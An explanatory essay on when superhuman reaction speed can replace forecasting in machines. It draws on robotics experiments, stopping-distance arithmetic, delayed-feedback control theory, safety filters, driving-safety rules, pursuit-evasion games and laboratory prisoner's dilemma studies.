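# When superhuman reaction speed substitutes for foresight and when it does not

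## Reaction, forecasting and reading intentions

A machine can avoid harm by reacting, which means responding to an event once it is observable, or by foresight, which means acting on an expectation of something it has not yet observed. People rely on foresight in many tasks, partly because they react slowly. The average person takes about 190 ms to react to a simple visual signal, according to *Instability and Information* (2015). Cameras, computers and motors can now detect a signal and respond several times faster. Engineers can therefore sometimes make a machine fast enough to avoid harm without forecasting, and the question is for which dangers that works.

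A robot hand at the University of Tokyo always beats people at rock-paper-scissors, relying almost entirely on speed. In *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (2015), Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa explained that a high-speed camera reads the player's hand every 2 ms. Software reduces each image to black and white, finds a fingertip, scans a line a few pixels back from it and counts how often the line crosses between black and white. That count gives the number of fingers showing, which identifies the shape. The robot then forms the shape that beats it. A person takes about 60 ms to form a shape. The robot starts moving about 30 ms after the person does and finishes within another 30 ms, a lag too short for the player to notice. According to the Tech Briefs article *Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot Has 100% Winning Rate*, a later version tracks the hand wherever it moves and matches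 its timing more closely.

The robot does not predict the player's throw. Its program classifies the current image without using the player's earlier throws or what people tend to choose. At 30 ms the player's hand is still forming its shape, so the robot chooses early, but it does so by counting fingers that are already visible.

### Latency and the time budget

Reaction latency is the time from when an event becomes observable until the system's response takes effect. For the robot, this is about 60 ms from the first movement of the player's hand. The time budget is the time from when a danger becomes observable until the last moment a response can prevent harm. In this game, the harm is a lost round and the budget is the roughly 60 ms in which the shape forms, so the robot responds just in time. A person with a latency of 190 ms would still be reacting when the round ended.

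If the player hid the hand behind a screen until the instant both throws count, the robot would be as fast as before but would have no time to react. Even a camera a hundred times faster would not help. The time available to react depends on the situation, which the opponent can change.

If the hand were hidden, a fast robot might still learn something from the arm. In ordinary play, the fingers form the throw only shortly before the reveal, after a few swings of the wrist. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026) measured how much those swings reveal by recording 38 pairs of people playing 300 games each in motion-capture suits. A classifier that used only the wrist movements identified the coming throw 47.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, and the first swing was as informative as the last. A robot that countered the classifier's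 guess would win a little under half its rounds. It would also need practice on each opponent, since the classifier was trained on about 200 of each player's games and tested on the rest. With the hand hidden, the robot would therefore no longer be certain to win, but prediction would still give it a modest edge.

### Forecasting things and forecasting people

Foresight covers three activities. A physical forecast uses the present motion or state of things to predict where they will go, without assuming anything about anyone's aims. An intent model estimates what another agent wants or plans in order to predict choices the agent has not yet made. Precaution means changing one's own position, speed or exposure before any particular danger appears.

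A robot arm catching a rolling golf ball has to forecast the ball's motion but has no intentions to read. In the hardware test of *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026), the ball rolls down a board tilted by about 3° while a camera follows it at 90 frames a second. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where the ball will cross a catch line. The filter uses a map of the ball's acceleration, which the researchers fitted to 72 recorded rolls with a typical error of 2.5 mm. The open gripper leaves about 5 mm on either side of the ball, so it can tolerate errors of that size. The arm needs time to travel, so it commits to a catch when the ball is still between 0.45 and 0.85 s away.

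Psychologists long disagreed about whether people catch a ball by predicting where it will land or by following simple visual rules, such as running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, computed the best strategy for a simulated catcher with delayed and noisy vision. When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, the best strategy reproduced the simple rules. When the delay was long relative to the flight, and the flight was regular enough to predict, the catcher did better to turn and run to the expected landing point. A delay of about 200 ms hardly matters to a baseball outfielder, who has about 3 s, but it is crucial for the catcher behind the plate, who often has a fraction of a second.

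This supports the idea that cutting latency can replace a physical forecast, with one exception. Belousov and colleagues also simulated balls that flew over the catcher's head too fast to reach by running backwards. The catcher had to look away from the ball and sprint, relying on a prediction. Lower latency would not have removed that need, because the limit was running speed.

People are harder to forecast than balls, though they are far from random. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, choosing each throw at random with equal probability is the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation in repeated rock-paper-scissors. People are poor at being random, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, built a program to exploit this.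 Its main version runs five statistical models, which predict the next throw from the last one, two, three, four or five throws, and follows whichever model has scored best over the previous five rounds. The program never sees the player's hand, and players had 40 s to choose on a screen, so reaction speed gave no advantage. It finished ahead of more than 95% of 52 people over 300 rounds. Against one of them it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47. That margin was unusually large. A ten-model version, which eleven of the people played, averaged only about 36 more wins than losses.

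Players with more detailed models of their opponent seem to do better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how 411 people and four language models played against the same 15 computer opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did. The researchers then searched for the simplest program that reproduced each player's choices. The program for people tracked how often the opponent used each move. The programs for the Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 was more detailed still. These programs are hypotheses about behaviour, and nobody has shown that the players' minds or circuits work that way. Among the opponents with fixed strategies, the most complex one held every player to little better than chance.

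These are thin models of intent, since they capture habits more than wishes. Even so, they and the Tokyo robot fail under opposite conditions. Against someone who chose by rolling a die, a predictor would win a third of its rounds in the long run, while the robot would win them all. Hiding the opponent's hand behind a screen would make the robot fail but would not affect the predictor. When a player can see a little and remember a little, memory may be more useful. Keck and colleagues looked at decisive games in which the opponent's wrist movement pointed to one reply and the player's own record of wins and losses pointed to another. Players won 60.6% of those games when their choice matched the record and 42.7% when it matched the movement cue. The researchers inferred which cue a player had followed from the choices themselves, so this comparison is only suggestive.

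### Anticipation inside a trained policy

A reactive policy is a rule that maps the present observation directly to an action, without looking ahead at the moment of acting. The Tokyo robot runs such a policy and has no foresight, but a trained reactive policy may have some, because training can build in anticipation beforehand.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, trained a humanoid robot to catch boxes thrown by people. A box reaches the robot about a second after release, and the median delay from camera to control is 69 ms. The controller issues new joint commands every 20 ms. It never explicitly computes the box's path, but it keeps an internal summary of the box as a vector of eight numbers. In simulation, the researchers could roughly estimate the box's current position from this vector, even when the incoming data were at least 80 ms old. The typical error was 0.33 m, compared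 with 0.6 to 0.7 m when the old data were treated as current. Training had rewarded catches under deliberate delays of 20 to 60 ms, and a controller can only do well under such delays by allowing for the box's motion.

A second controller, trained without the varied delays, caught 5 to 11 percentage points fewer boxes at every delay tested. With 60 ms of added delay, it caught 65.8%, while the delay-trained controller caught 72.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeat tests differ by up to 6 points, so the consistent gap across delays is better evidence than the gap at any one delay. Built-in anticipation also has limits, since even the delay-trained controller caught only 19.7% with 160 ms of added delay.

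Training can also produce a system that looks ahead as it acts, even if nobody designed it to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and had no explicit model of the game. Simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity, square by square, which way it would later push the boxes. When the researchers altered those internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Such agents are usually called "model-free", but that label describes how engineers built them and is a poor guide to whether they plan.

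There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps, and that succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, falling short by at most a fraction δ. They proved that anyone who can question such an agent about enough goals can reconstruct how its environment works. If an action leads to a given outcome with true probability *P*, the reconstructed probability is off by at most

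√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error is at most 0.1 for an even chance (*P* = 0.5), a faultless agent (δ = 0) and goals of up to 51 steps. Longer goals require a more accurate model. A counterpart to the theorem shows that the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about how the environment works, even when it is optimal. The rock-paper-scissors robot is close to that case because it responds to a single throw and does not need to plan beyond it.

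The proof assumes that the agent observes everything, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The other two assumptions are more of a problem for safety because they rule out irreversible outcomes and opponents who learn.

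### Precaution and stopping distance

Precaution needs neither a trajectory nor a theory of anyone's mind. A driver who slows down beside a row of parked cars has not predicted that a child will step out. The arithmetic of stopping shows what the slower speed buys. A vehicle travelling at speed *v*, with reaction latency τ and braking deceleration *a*, covers a distance of

*d* = *v*·τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

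before it comes to rest. Brake's *Stopping distances*, a fact page from a British road-safety charity, calls the two parts thinking distance and braking distance. Take 17 mph (7.6 m/s), about the speed of a driverless car before it struck a child in Santa Monica in 2026, and hard braking at 8 m/s².

| Speed | Latency | Thinking distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 1.0 s | 7.6 m | 3.6 m | 11.2 m |
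| 17 mph | 0.2 s | 1.5 m | 3.6 m | 5.1 m |
| 17 mph | 0 s | 0 m | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| 10 mph | 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 1.2 m | 5.7 m |
| 10 mph | 0.2 s | 0.9 m | 1.2 m | 2.1 m |

At 17 mph, cutting latency from 1.0 s to 0.2 s shortens the stopping distance by about 6 m, which is more than half the total stopping distance and could easily decide whether a car hits someone. Cutting it from 0.2 s to zero removes another 1.5 m. Faster reactions can't shorten the stopping distance any further, because they reduce only the thinking distance. Driving more slowly also reduces the braking distance, which is proportional to the square of the speed. A car with a latency of 0.2 s at 10 mph therefore stops in less distance than a car with no latency at 17 mph.

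At higher speeds, braking accounts for most of the stopping distance. The Texas Department of Transportation's design table *9.2.6 Stopping Sight Distance* assumes a reaction time of 2.5 s and gentler braking of 11.2 ft/s². At 85 mph it gives 312 ft for reaction and 694 ft for braking, so even a driver who reacted instantly would save less than a third of the distance.

The same formula gives the time available to react. If a person steps out 6 m ahead of the car, the brakes must take hold within 0.31 s at 17 mph, which a fast machine can manage and most drivers cannot. At 10 mph the limit is 1.06 s, which is enough for a driver with a latency of 1.0 s. If the person steps out 3 m ahead, a car at 17 mph cannot stop in time however quickly it reacts, while the machine with a 0.2 s latency stops with almost a metre to spare at 10 mph. The drawback of slowing down as a precaution is that the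 car must also go slowly when nobody is behind the parked cars.

Evidence on how far these distinctions hold outside a game or a formula comes from mathematical theory, strategic games and experiments that change only a machine's latency. It also comes from records of fast systems on roads, in the air, on stock exchanges, in missile defence and in computer security, including investigations of some of their accidents. The newest evidence comes from tests of runtime guards, software that checks an AI agent's actions while it works and can block, change or halt them.

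## What theory says about delay and worst cases

### Feedback under delay

A swinging pendulum comes to rest on its own, so it doesn't need a fast controller. A chemical reaction that heats itself speeds up as it gets hotter, so a controller must correct it before it runs away. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) describes this difference using the delay margin, the longest delay up to which a single controller can keep a system stable. A system that is stable on its own has an infinite margin, because a controller that does nothing works at any delay. The margin is therefore of interest only for unstable systems.

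In the simplest of these, a deviation *y* from the desired value grows as e^(λ*t*) when left alone. Proportional feedback pushes back in proportion to the deviation it measured τ seconds earlier, where τ is the reaction latency:

d*y*/d*t* = λ·*y*(*t*) − *k*·*y*(*t* − τ).

Without latency, any gain *k* greater than λ brings the deviation back to zero. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, proved that no gain works once the latency reaches 1/λ. For any particular gain the limit is stricter:

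τ < arccos(λ/*k*) / √(*k*² − λ²).

Suppose the deviation doubles every 0.5 s. Then the growth rate λ is about 1.39 per second and the latency limit 1/λ is about 0.72 s, but a controller with latency near that limit barely works. A gain of 1.1λ tolerates 0.68 s of latency, but it would take 5 s to halve the deviation even with no latency. With no latency, a gain of 2λ would halve it in 0.5 s and a gain of 5λ in 0.125 s, but these gains tolerate only 0.44 s and 0.20 s of latency, respectively. Strong corrections need fast reactions because a strong push that arrives late overshoots.

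A controller with an accurate model can get round this limit. Instead of responding to the deviation it has just measured, it responds to the deviation it expects at the moment its command takes effect. For the simple system above, Kunisch and Rodrigues's predictor becomes

*y*(*t* + τ) = e^(λτ)·*y*(*t*) + ∫ e^(λ(*t* − *s*))·*u*(*s*) d*s*, with *s* running from *t* − τ to *t*.

The first term is the present deviation after τ seconds of growth. The second adds the effect of the commands *u* that the controller has sent but that have not yet arrived. If the model is exact and nothing else disturbs the system, this physical forecast fully substitutes for speed, because after an initial wait of τ, the deviation shrinks just as it would without latency.

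The forecast cannot include a disturbance that arrives during the delay τ. If outside pushes can shift the system by at most *W* per second, the forecast can be wrong by as much as *W*(e^(λτ) − 1)/λ. With a doubling time of 0.5 s and pushes of up to 1 cm/s, the maximum error is 0.23 cm at a latency of 0.2 s and 10.8 cm at 2 s. No controller can do better, since none can respond to a push before τ has passed. Forecast errors caused by an inaccurate model also grow with the delay. If the true doubling time is 0.45 s instead of 0.5 s, a forecast 0.2 s ahead is about 3% too low, while one 2 s ahead is 27% too low. Low latency therefore helps even a controller that predicts well.

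Other moving agents are a large source of such errors. In *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) designed a controller that predicts its own machine's motion and allows for what its surroundings might do during the delay. It lets a safety margin, such as the spare distance to the car in front, shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin runs out. It also makes allowance for the largest loss of margin that errors about the surroundings could cause. They tested this allowance in a simulation, without delay, of an automated car following a human driver. Without the allowance, the controller stayed safe when it had exact data about the car ahead but broke the safety limit when the data contained measurement errors. Adding the allowance kept it safe despite those errors. The method needs a known bound on the errors, and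 a loose bound makes the car keep further back than necessary.

Latency can also make a controller demand more than a machine's brakes or motors can deliver, because a late correction has to be large. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, derived a condition under which a predicting controller can stay within both the safety limit and its actuators' limits. They validated it on a car-following example in which commands take effect late.

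Advance warning can do the same job as speed. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, modelled a mountain biker who must absorb bumps and follow a winding trail. In their model the delay that matters is

*T* = signalling delay + other internal delays − advance warning,

and it adds max(0, *T*) to the worst-case error. A bump gives no warning, so every millisecond counts. A bend is visible beforehand, and once the warning exceeds the rider's latency, reacting faster brings no further benefit. The researchers also had people steer along a trail on a screen while a motor jerked the wheel. The errors from bumps alone and from bends alone roughly added up to the error when both were present (the correlation was 0.57). That fits a division of labour between a quick reflex for the bumps and slower planning for the trail.

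### States with no way out

In these models, a small delay makes a controller perform slightly worse. Collisions are different because a machine can become unable to avoid one before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines these as states from which the robot eventually collides with an obstacle whatever path it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles can move.

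*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a robotics textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. It will hit the wall in about 0.07 s, and neither braking nor steering can prevent that. If the vehicle can only brake, at 8 m/s², a collision at that speed is inevitable once it is within 48 m of the wall. At 10 km/h, the distance is half a metre. Latency increases these distances. At 100 km/h, a latency of 0.2 s adds 5.6 m and a latency of 1 s adds 28 m.

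A robot can avoid states of inevitable collision only if it can recognise them in advance, which is hard because it would have to show that every possible manoeuvre fails. Early methods tried only a sample of manoeuvres and could miss one that worked. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) uses reachable sets instead of sampling. A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in at a certain time, given its starting point and the limits on how it can move.

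### Safety filters

Engineers can also use reachable sets to add a safety check to a controller built for another purpose. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews many such checks and finds the same three parts in all of them: a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that provides a way to stay safe, and an intervention rule that replaces or adjusts actions the monitor rejects.

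Consider a delivery robot that moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a latency of 0.1 s. A person nearby can run at up to 3 m/s in any direction. The filter has to prevent the robot from hitting the person while it is moving, and its fallback is to brake. Before each action it does the following:

1. It calculates where the robot would be after the action.
2. It calculates where the robot would go if it then braked to a stop. From 2 m/s this takes 1.1 s and 1.2 m, including the latency.
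3. It calculates everywhere the person could be during that time, which is a circle growing to a radius of 3.3 m.
4. If the robot's path stays clear of the circle, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the robot brakes.

Braking is safe at that moment because the filter checked it one step earlier, before allowing the previous action. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore always has a braking option that the filter has already checked, whatever the main controller proposes.

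The robot needs 4.5 m of clear space when the person is straight ahead. With a latency of 1 s it would need 9 m, because both the robot and the person would travel further before the robot stopped. With no latency it would still need 4 m, because the person keeps moving while the robot brakes.

The filter has to cover every place the person could reach within 1.1 s. Those places are the same whether the person is running to catch the robot or trying to avoid it, so the calculation depends on the person's top speed and not on their intentions. Hsu and colleagues represent other agents as a disturbance *d* that can take any value within a bounded set *D*. The guarantee holds only if the person's motion stays within *D*, so it fails if *D* was set for someone on foot and the person is riding a bicycle faster than that.

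A braking fallback can be needlessly cautious, since swerving might have been enough. The least restrictive filter comes from working out the best possible fallback for every state. Let *g*(*x*) be the distance between state *x* and the nearest failure, negative if the failure has already happened. The calculation starts at a final time with *V* = *g* and works backwards:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(next state) }.

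The robot chooses the action *u* that keeps the smallest future distance as large as possible, assuming the disturbance then reduces it as much as possible. *V* is the resulting distance, calculated backward in time until it stops changing. States with a negative *V* are the points of no return, and the filter intervenes only when an action could lead to one of them.

All this looking ahead can take place before the robot is switched on. Once a computer has stored *V* in a table, the filter needs only the table and the present state, which makes it a reactive policy with anticipation built in, like the box-catching humanoid's. But the computation needed to build the table grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Many filters therefore use a simpler fallback and a smaller set of permitted states. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*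 (2026) compares three such designs by the conditions under which each does not override the main controller.

A robot that ignores people's intentions is too cautious around those who would have given way. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that in crowds the set of possible inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They proposed estimating the probability of a collision instead, and allowing for people's reactions to the robot. Other designers use predictions of behaviour to shrink the set *D*. Hsu and colleagues point out that filters designed this way usually lose the guarantee of safety at all times unless the designer adds assumptions about how people behave, and that a probabilistic filter can fail when someone does something to which the model gave a low probability.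 In this framework, an intent model lets the robot get more done, but the proof of safety has to rest on something else.

Some researchers want to extend these filters to conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system's advice about heating food could lead to an accident, so a filter changes the wording to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The worst-case calculation requires a bound on what a person might do, and it is much harder to bound someone's responses to a sentence than their top running speed.

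### A safe following distance

A car on a busy road cannot allow for everything that other cars could physically do. If the cars around it in the middle lane of a motorway all steered into it, nothing it did would protect it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-systems company Mobileye, responded to this problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) with a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which protects a car against "reasonable" worst cases.

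The simplest rule covers one car following another. The front car may brake suddenly. The rear car may still be speeding up when that happens, and it begins to brake only after its response time τ. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*τ + ½*p*τ² + (*v* + *p*τ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* the speed of the front car, *p* the most the rear car may accelerate during its response time, *b* the braking that the rear car promises to achieve and *B* the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first three terms are the stopping distance of a car that was accelerating, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

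The model leaves the values to regulators. For illustration, the table assumes that both cars travel at 25 m/s (56 mph), *p* is 2 m/s² and *b* is 6 m/s².

| Response time of rear car | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 47.7 m | 55.5 m | 86.8 m |
| 0.2 s | 19.7 m | 27.6 m | 58.8 m |
| 0 s | 13.0 m | 20.8 m | 52.1 m |

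Cutting the response time from 1.0 s to 0.2 s reduces the distance by 28 m in every column. The car achieves this large gain without guessing whether the driver in front is about to brake. The rest of the distance depends on what the rear car assumes, including how hard the front car can brake. A car that reacts in 0.2 s and keeps 19.7 m behind is almost 8 m too close if the front car can brake at 10 m/s².

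The value of *B* is therefore a crude forecast of how hard other drivers will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say explicitly that it need not be a physical limit. They assume the front car will not brake harder than *B*, even if it could, because assuming the extreme would mean the rear car had to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

Other rules contain similar assumptions. A car with the right of way may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. A car may assume that nothing will dart out from behind a parked bus faster than a set speed, and that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from the next car. The model also requires a car to take evasive action when someone breaks the rules, provided this would not cause another accident. If evasion is impossible, the collision happens and whoever broke the rules is responsible under the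 model.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions can occur if every road user follows all the rules. They also proved that in single-lane traffic, a car that follows the rules never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. The second result is more useful on a real road because it depends on fewer people behaving well.

### Pursuit and evasion

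An opponent trying to cause harm will not keep to reasonable assumptions about its behavior. The mathematics for that case goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) credits him with founding the field. Isaacs showed that whether a pursuer catches an evader can be turned into a contest over the closest distance between them, which the pursuer tries to minimize and the evader tries to maximize. The backward calculation of *V* solves a version of this contest, with the robot as the evader.

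In such a game the best reply can depend on the present state alone. Suppose a pursuer who runs at 8 m/s starts 20 m behind an evader who runs at 6 m/s in an open field. If the pursuer always runs straight towards the evader, the gap closes by at least 2 m every second, so the chase lasts at most 10 s, and less if the evader swerves. The pursuer doesn't need to guess which way the evader will turn or to remember earlier turns. If the speeds were reversed, the evader could always escape, however well the pursuer predicted its turns.

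A pursuer who sees the evader's position late is guaranteed only to get within the distance the evader runs during the delay. For an evader running at 6 m/s, that distance is 0.6 m with a delay of 0.1 s and 3 m with a delay of 0.5 s. A pursuer with an arm's reach of 0.8 m is therefore certain to catch the evader with the shorter delay but not with the longer one.

The result requires both players to see the whole state, including anything that affects later movement, such as speed or remaining fuel. They must also know the limits on each other's movement, and their aims must be exactly opposed. Finally, which player commits first at each instant must not matter. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this last condition because whoever commits first loses, and the Tokyo robot wins by committing second.

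The condition about opposed aims matters less for safety than the others. If the other agent is not hostile, the guarantee of a strategy designed for a hostile one still holds, though another strategy might have done better. An adaptive opponent gains nothing by studying the strategy, because the calculation already assumed the best possible counter-move. To defeat the strategy, the opponent has to break the conditions behind the guarantee, for example by hiding, moving faster than expected or feeding false readings to the sensors.

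Hiding is common on ordinary roads, so researchers have extended the theory to cover it. Hsu and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Fisac on a robot approaching a blind corner. The robot's filter allows for a pursuer anywhere out of view and checks that the robot would see them in time to avoid them. The robot therefore takes a precaution backed by a proof, slowing down or taking a wider path around the corner, without estimating how likely it is that anyone is there.

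### When planning beat habit

These guarantees cover the worst case, but an animal or a machine may also care about its average chances. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) studied why land animals seem to plan more than fish by simulating a prey animal trying to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. Vision reaches around a hundred times further on land than in water, where an animal often sees a threat only about a second before it must act. Fish rely on very fast escape responses, which *A short natural history of mental time travels* attributes to a dedicated pathway in their brains.

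The simulated prey either planned its moves or acted from habit. Before each step, a planning prey considered possible moves and the predator's replies, examining up to 5,000 future states and looking about six moves ahead. A prey acting from habit picked a route that had worked before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. The researchers compared the two across 200 grids whose clutter ranged from 0 to 0.9 on an entropy scale.

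Planning gave prey a significantly better survival rate than habit only at medium levels of clutter, from 0.4 to 0.6, where open areas alternated with cover as in a savanna (*p* < 10⁻⁴). Mugan and MacIver plotted the survival rates and reported the comparison as a significance test, which doesn't measure the size of the gap. The difference was not significant in open or dense grids, where successful routes were much alike, often following the edges, so a remembered route worked as well as a new plan. In the patchy grids, the prey could hide, double back or lure the predator to one side of an obstacle, and the right choice depended on where the predator was.

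The benefit of planning also depended on how far the prey could see. In the patchy grids, prey that planned with short vision did no better than prey that followed habit with long vision (*p* = 0.28). Another version of the prey planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas, where many routes were available, and followed habit elsewhere. In patchy grids, its survival did not differ significantly from that of a prey that always planned.

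These results are weaker evidence about reaction speed than they seem, because the habitual prey did not react to the predator at all once it had chosen a route. The study did not include a stronger rival to the planner, such as a policy that responded to the predator's position at every step, as in Isaacs's games. The planner also had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, which real prey would not have. The simulations do support the narrower claim that a fixed response fails when several routes are open and the opponent's position determines which is safe, so an agent has to work out the safe route either on the spot or beforehand for every position.

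### What a proof covers

Proofs are attractive in this field partly because testing is slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the rate of fatal accidents in human driving to be about one per million hours and suggested that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours of test driving, or 30 billion miles, and a change to the software would mean starting again. Even a test of that length would be weak evidence. They showed that a system with one fatal accident per million hours has at least a 13% chance of completing a million hours without any.

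A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every case within its limits, including cases that nobody has thought of. Computers can also check the reasoning. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules prevent collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. The researchers turned the proved model into working code through steps that preserve the proof. They then ran simulations in which monitors measured how well the cars' behaviour matched the model.

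Such monitors are needed because the proof covers only the model. It shows that low latency, adequate brakes and sufficient distance are enough to prevent a collision if the other car stays within its assumed limits, but it cannot show that real cars stay within them, that the sensors report the right distance or that the road is dry. Hsu and colleagues describe every guarantee of this kind as tied to an operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system.

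Checking those conditions still requires data, but collecting it is easier than counting fatal accidents. Hard braking is far more common than fatal accidents, so a fleet of cars could measure fairly quickly how often the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s².

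## Strategic games: what quick replies settle and what they leave open

### Moving second

In a simultaneous game, players choose without seeing each other's choices. A player who can see the other's move and still reply in time turns the game into a sequential one and moves second. The Tokyo rock-paper-scissors robot wins this way.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, moving second gains nothing. Suppose two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 18 and the other earns 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, earning 18 instead of 10 if the other cooperates and 4 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who sees the other's choice before choosing therefore still defects.

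Moving second can even be a disadvantage. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both pull over a little, they pass comfortably and score 2 each. If one keeps to the middle and the other drives onto the verge, the first scores 3 and the second 1. If both keep to the middle, they crash and score −10 each. When neither can see the other's choice in time, there is an equilibrium in which each driver keeps to the middle one time in twelve. In that equilibrium, they crash about once in 144 meetings and average 1.92 points each.

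If a machine replaces one of the drivers, and it always sees the other car's line in time and moves over when it has to, the crashes stop. But a driver who knows how the machine behaves can keep to the middle every time, so the machine always has to move over and its average falls to 1.

The machine would do better if it could commit itself to the middle, visibly and irreversibly, before the other driver chose. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to respond, because the other side then has to adjust.

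### Why quick replies sustain cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma changes when it lasts for a while and both players can switch at any moment. Suppose it lasts 60 s, and the points above are what a player would earn by spending the whole game in each situation. Write *x* for the lone defector's 18 points and *y* for the 4 points from mutual defection. A player who defects with time *R* left gains at the rate *x* − 10 until the partner replies, after a delay τ. From then on both defect, and the player loses at the rate 10 − *y*. Defecting therefore costs more than it gains if

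(10 − *y*)(*R* − τ) > (*x* − 10)τ.

With these payoffs, defecting is a mistake whenever the time left in the game, *R*, is more than 2.33 times the partner's reply time, τ. If the partner replies within 0.62 s, defecting is worthwhile only in the last 1.4 s. If the partner takes 7.5 s, it is worthwhile for the last 17.5 s.

The end of the game is still a problem. If both players expect a defection in the last second or so, each wants to defect slightly earlier than the other, and the same reasoning then applies to that earlier moment. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, this reasoning extends back to the first round and rules out cooperation. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, studied what happens as the rounds become infinitely short. The backward reasoning then fails, because no moment in continuous time has another immediately before it. In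 games like the prisoner's dilemma, if players repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than another and sometimes worse, the only remaining outcome is that both cooperate throughout.

Real players have some delay, so the result applies to them only approximately. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, worked out how good the approximation is, building on earlier work by Roy Radner. They considered a player who never defects first but copies a defection after a delay τ, now measured as a fraction of the whole game. Compared with someone who knew exactly when the partner would defect, this player loses at most

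(*x* + *y* − 10)τ.

The loss has two parts. The player earns nothing instead of *y* until the reply takes effect, and misses the extra *x* − 10 available from defecting just before the partner. With the payoffs above, the total is 12τ. A player whose reply is delayed by 1% of the game loses at most 0.12 points, and one delayed by an eighth loses up to 1.5. A player who cannot reply at all can lose 12 points, more than the 10 that full cooperation earns.

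The standard theory of finitely repeated games, by contrast, predicted constant defection, and another continuous-time model, by Bergin and MacLeod (1993), allowed almost any outcome. Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions in the laboratory.

### Laboratory tests

Their players were students in Santa Cruz who met a new anonymous partner every 60 s. In one version, they could switch choices whenever they liked, and the screen updated within 50 ms. In another, the 60 s were divided into eight rounds, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each round. The third had a single round. Payoffs and total time were the same in all three. The table gives the median share of time both players cooperated, after 12 practice games.

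| Lone defector earns | Mutual defection earns | Free switching | Eight rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four payoff sets | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

When players could switch freely, the median reply to a defection took 0.62 s. Pairs that did not start out cooperating usually began to within 3 s, and most players who defected at the end waited until the last 3 s.

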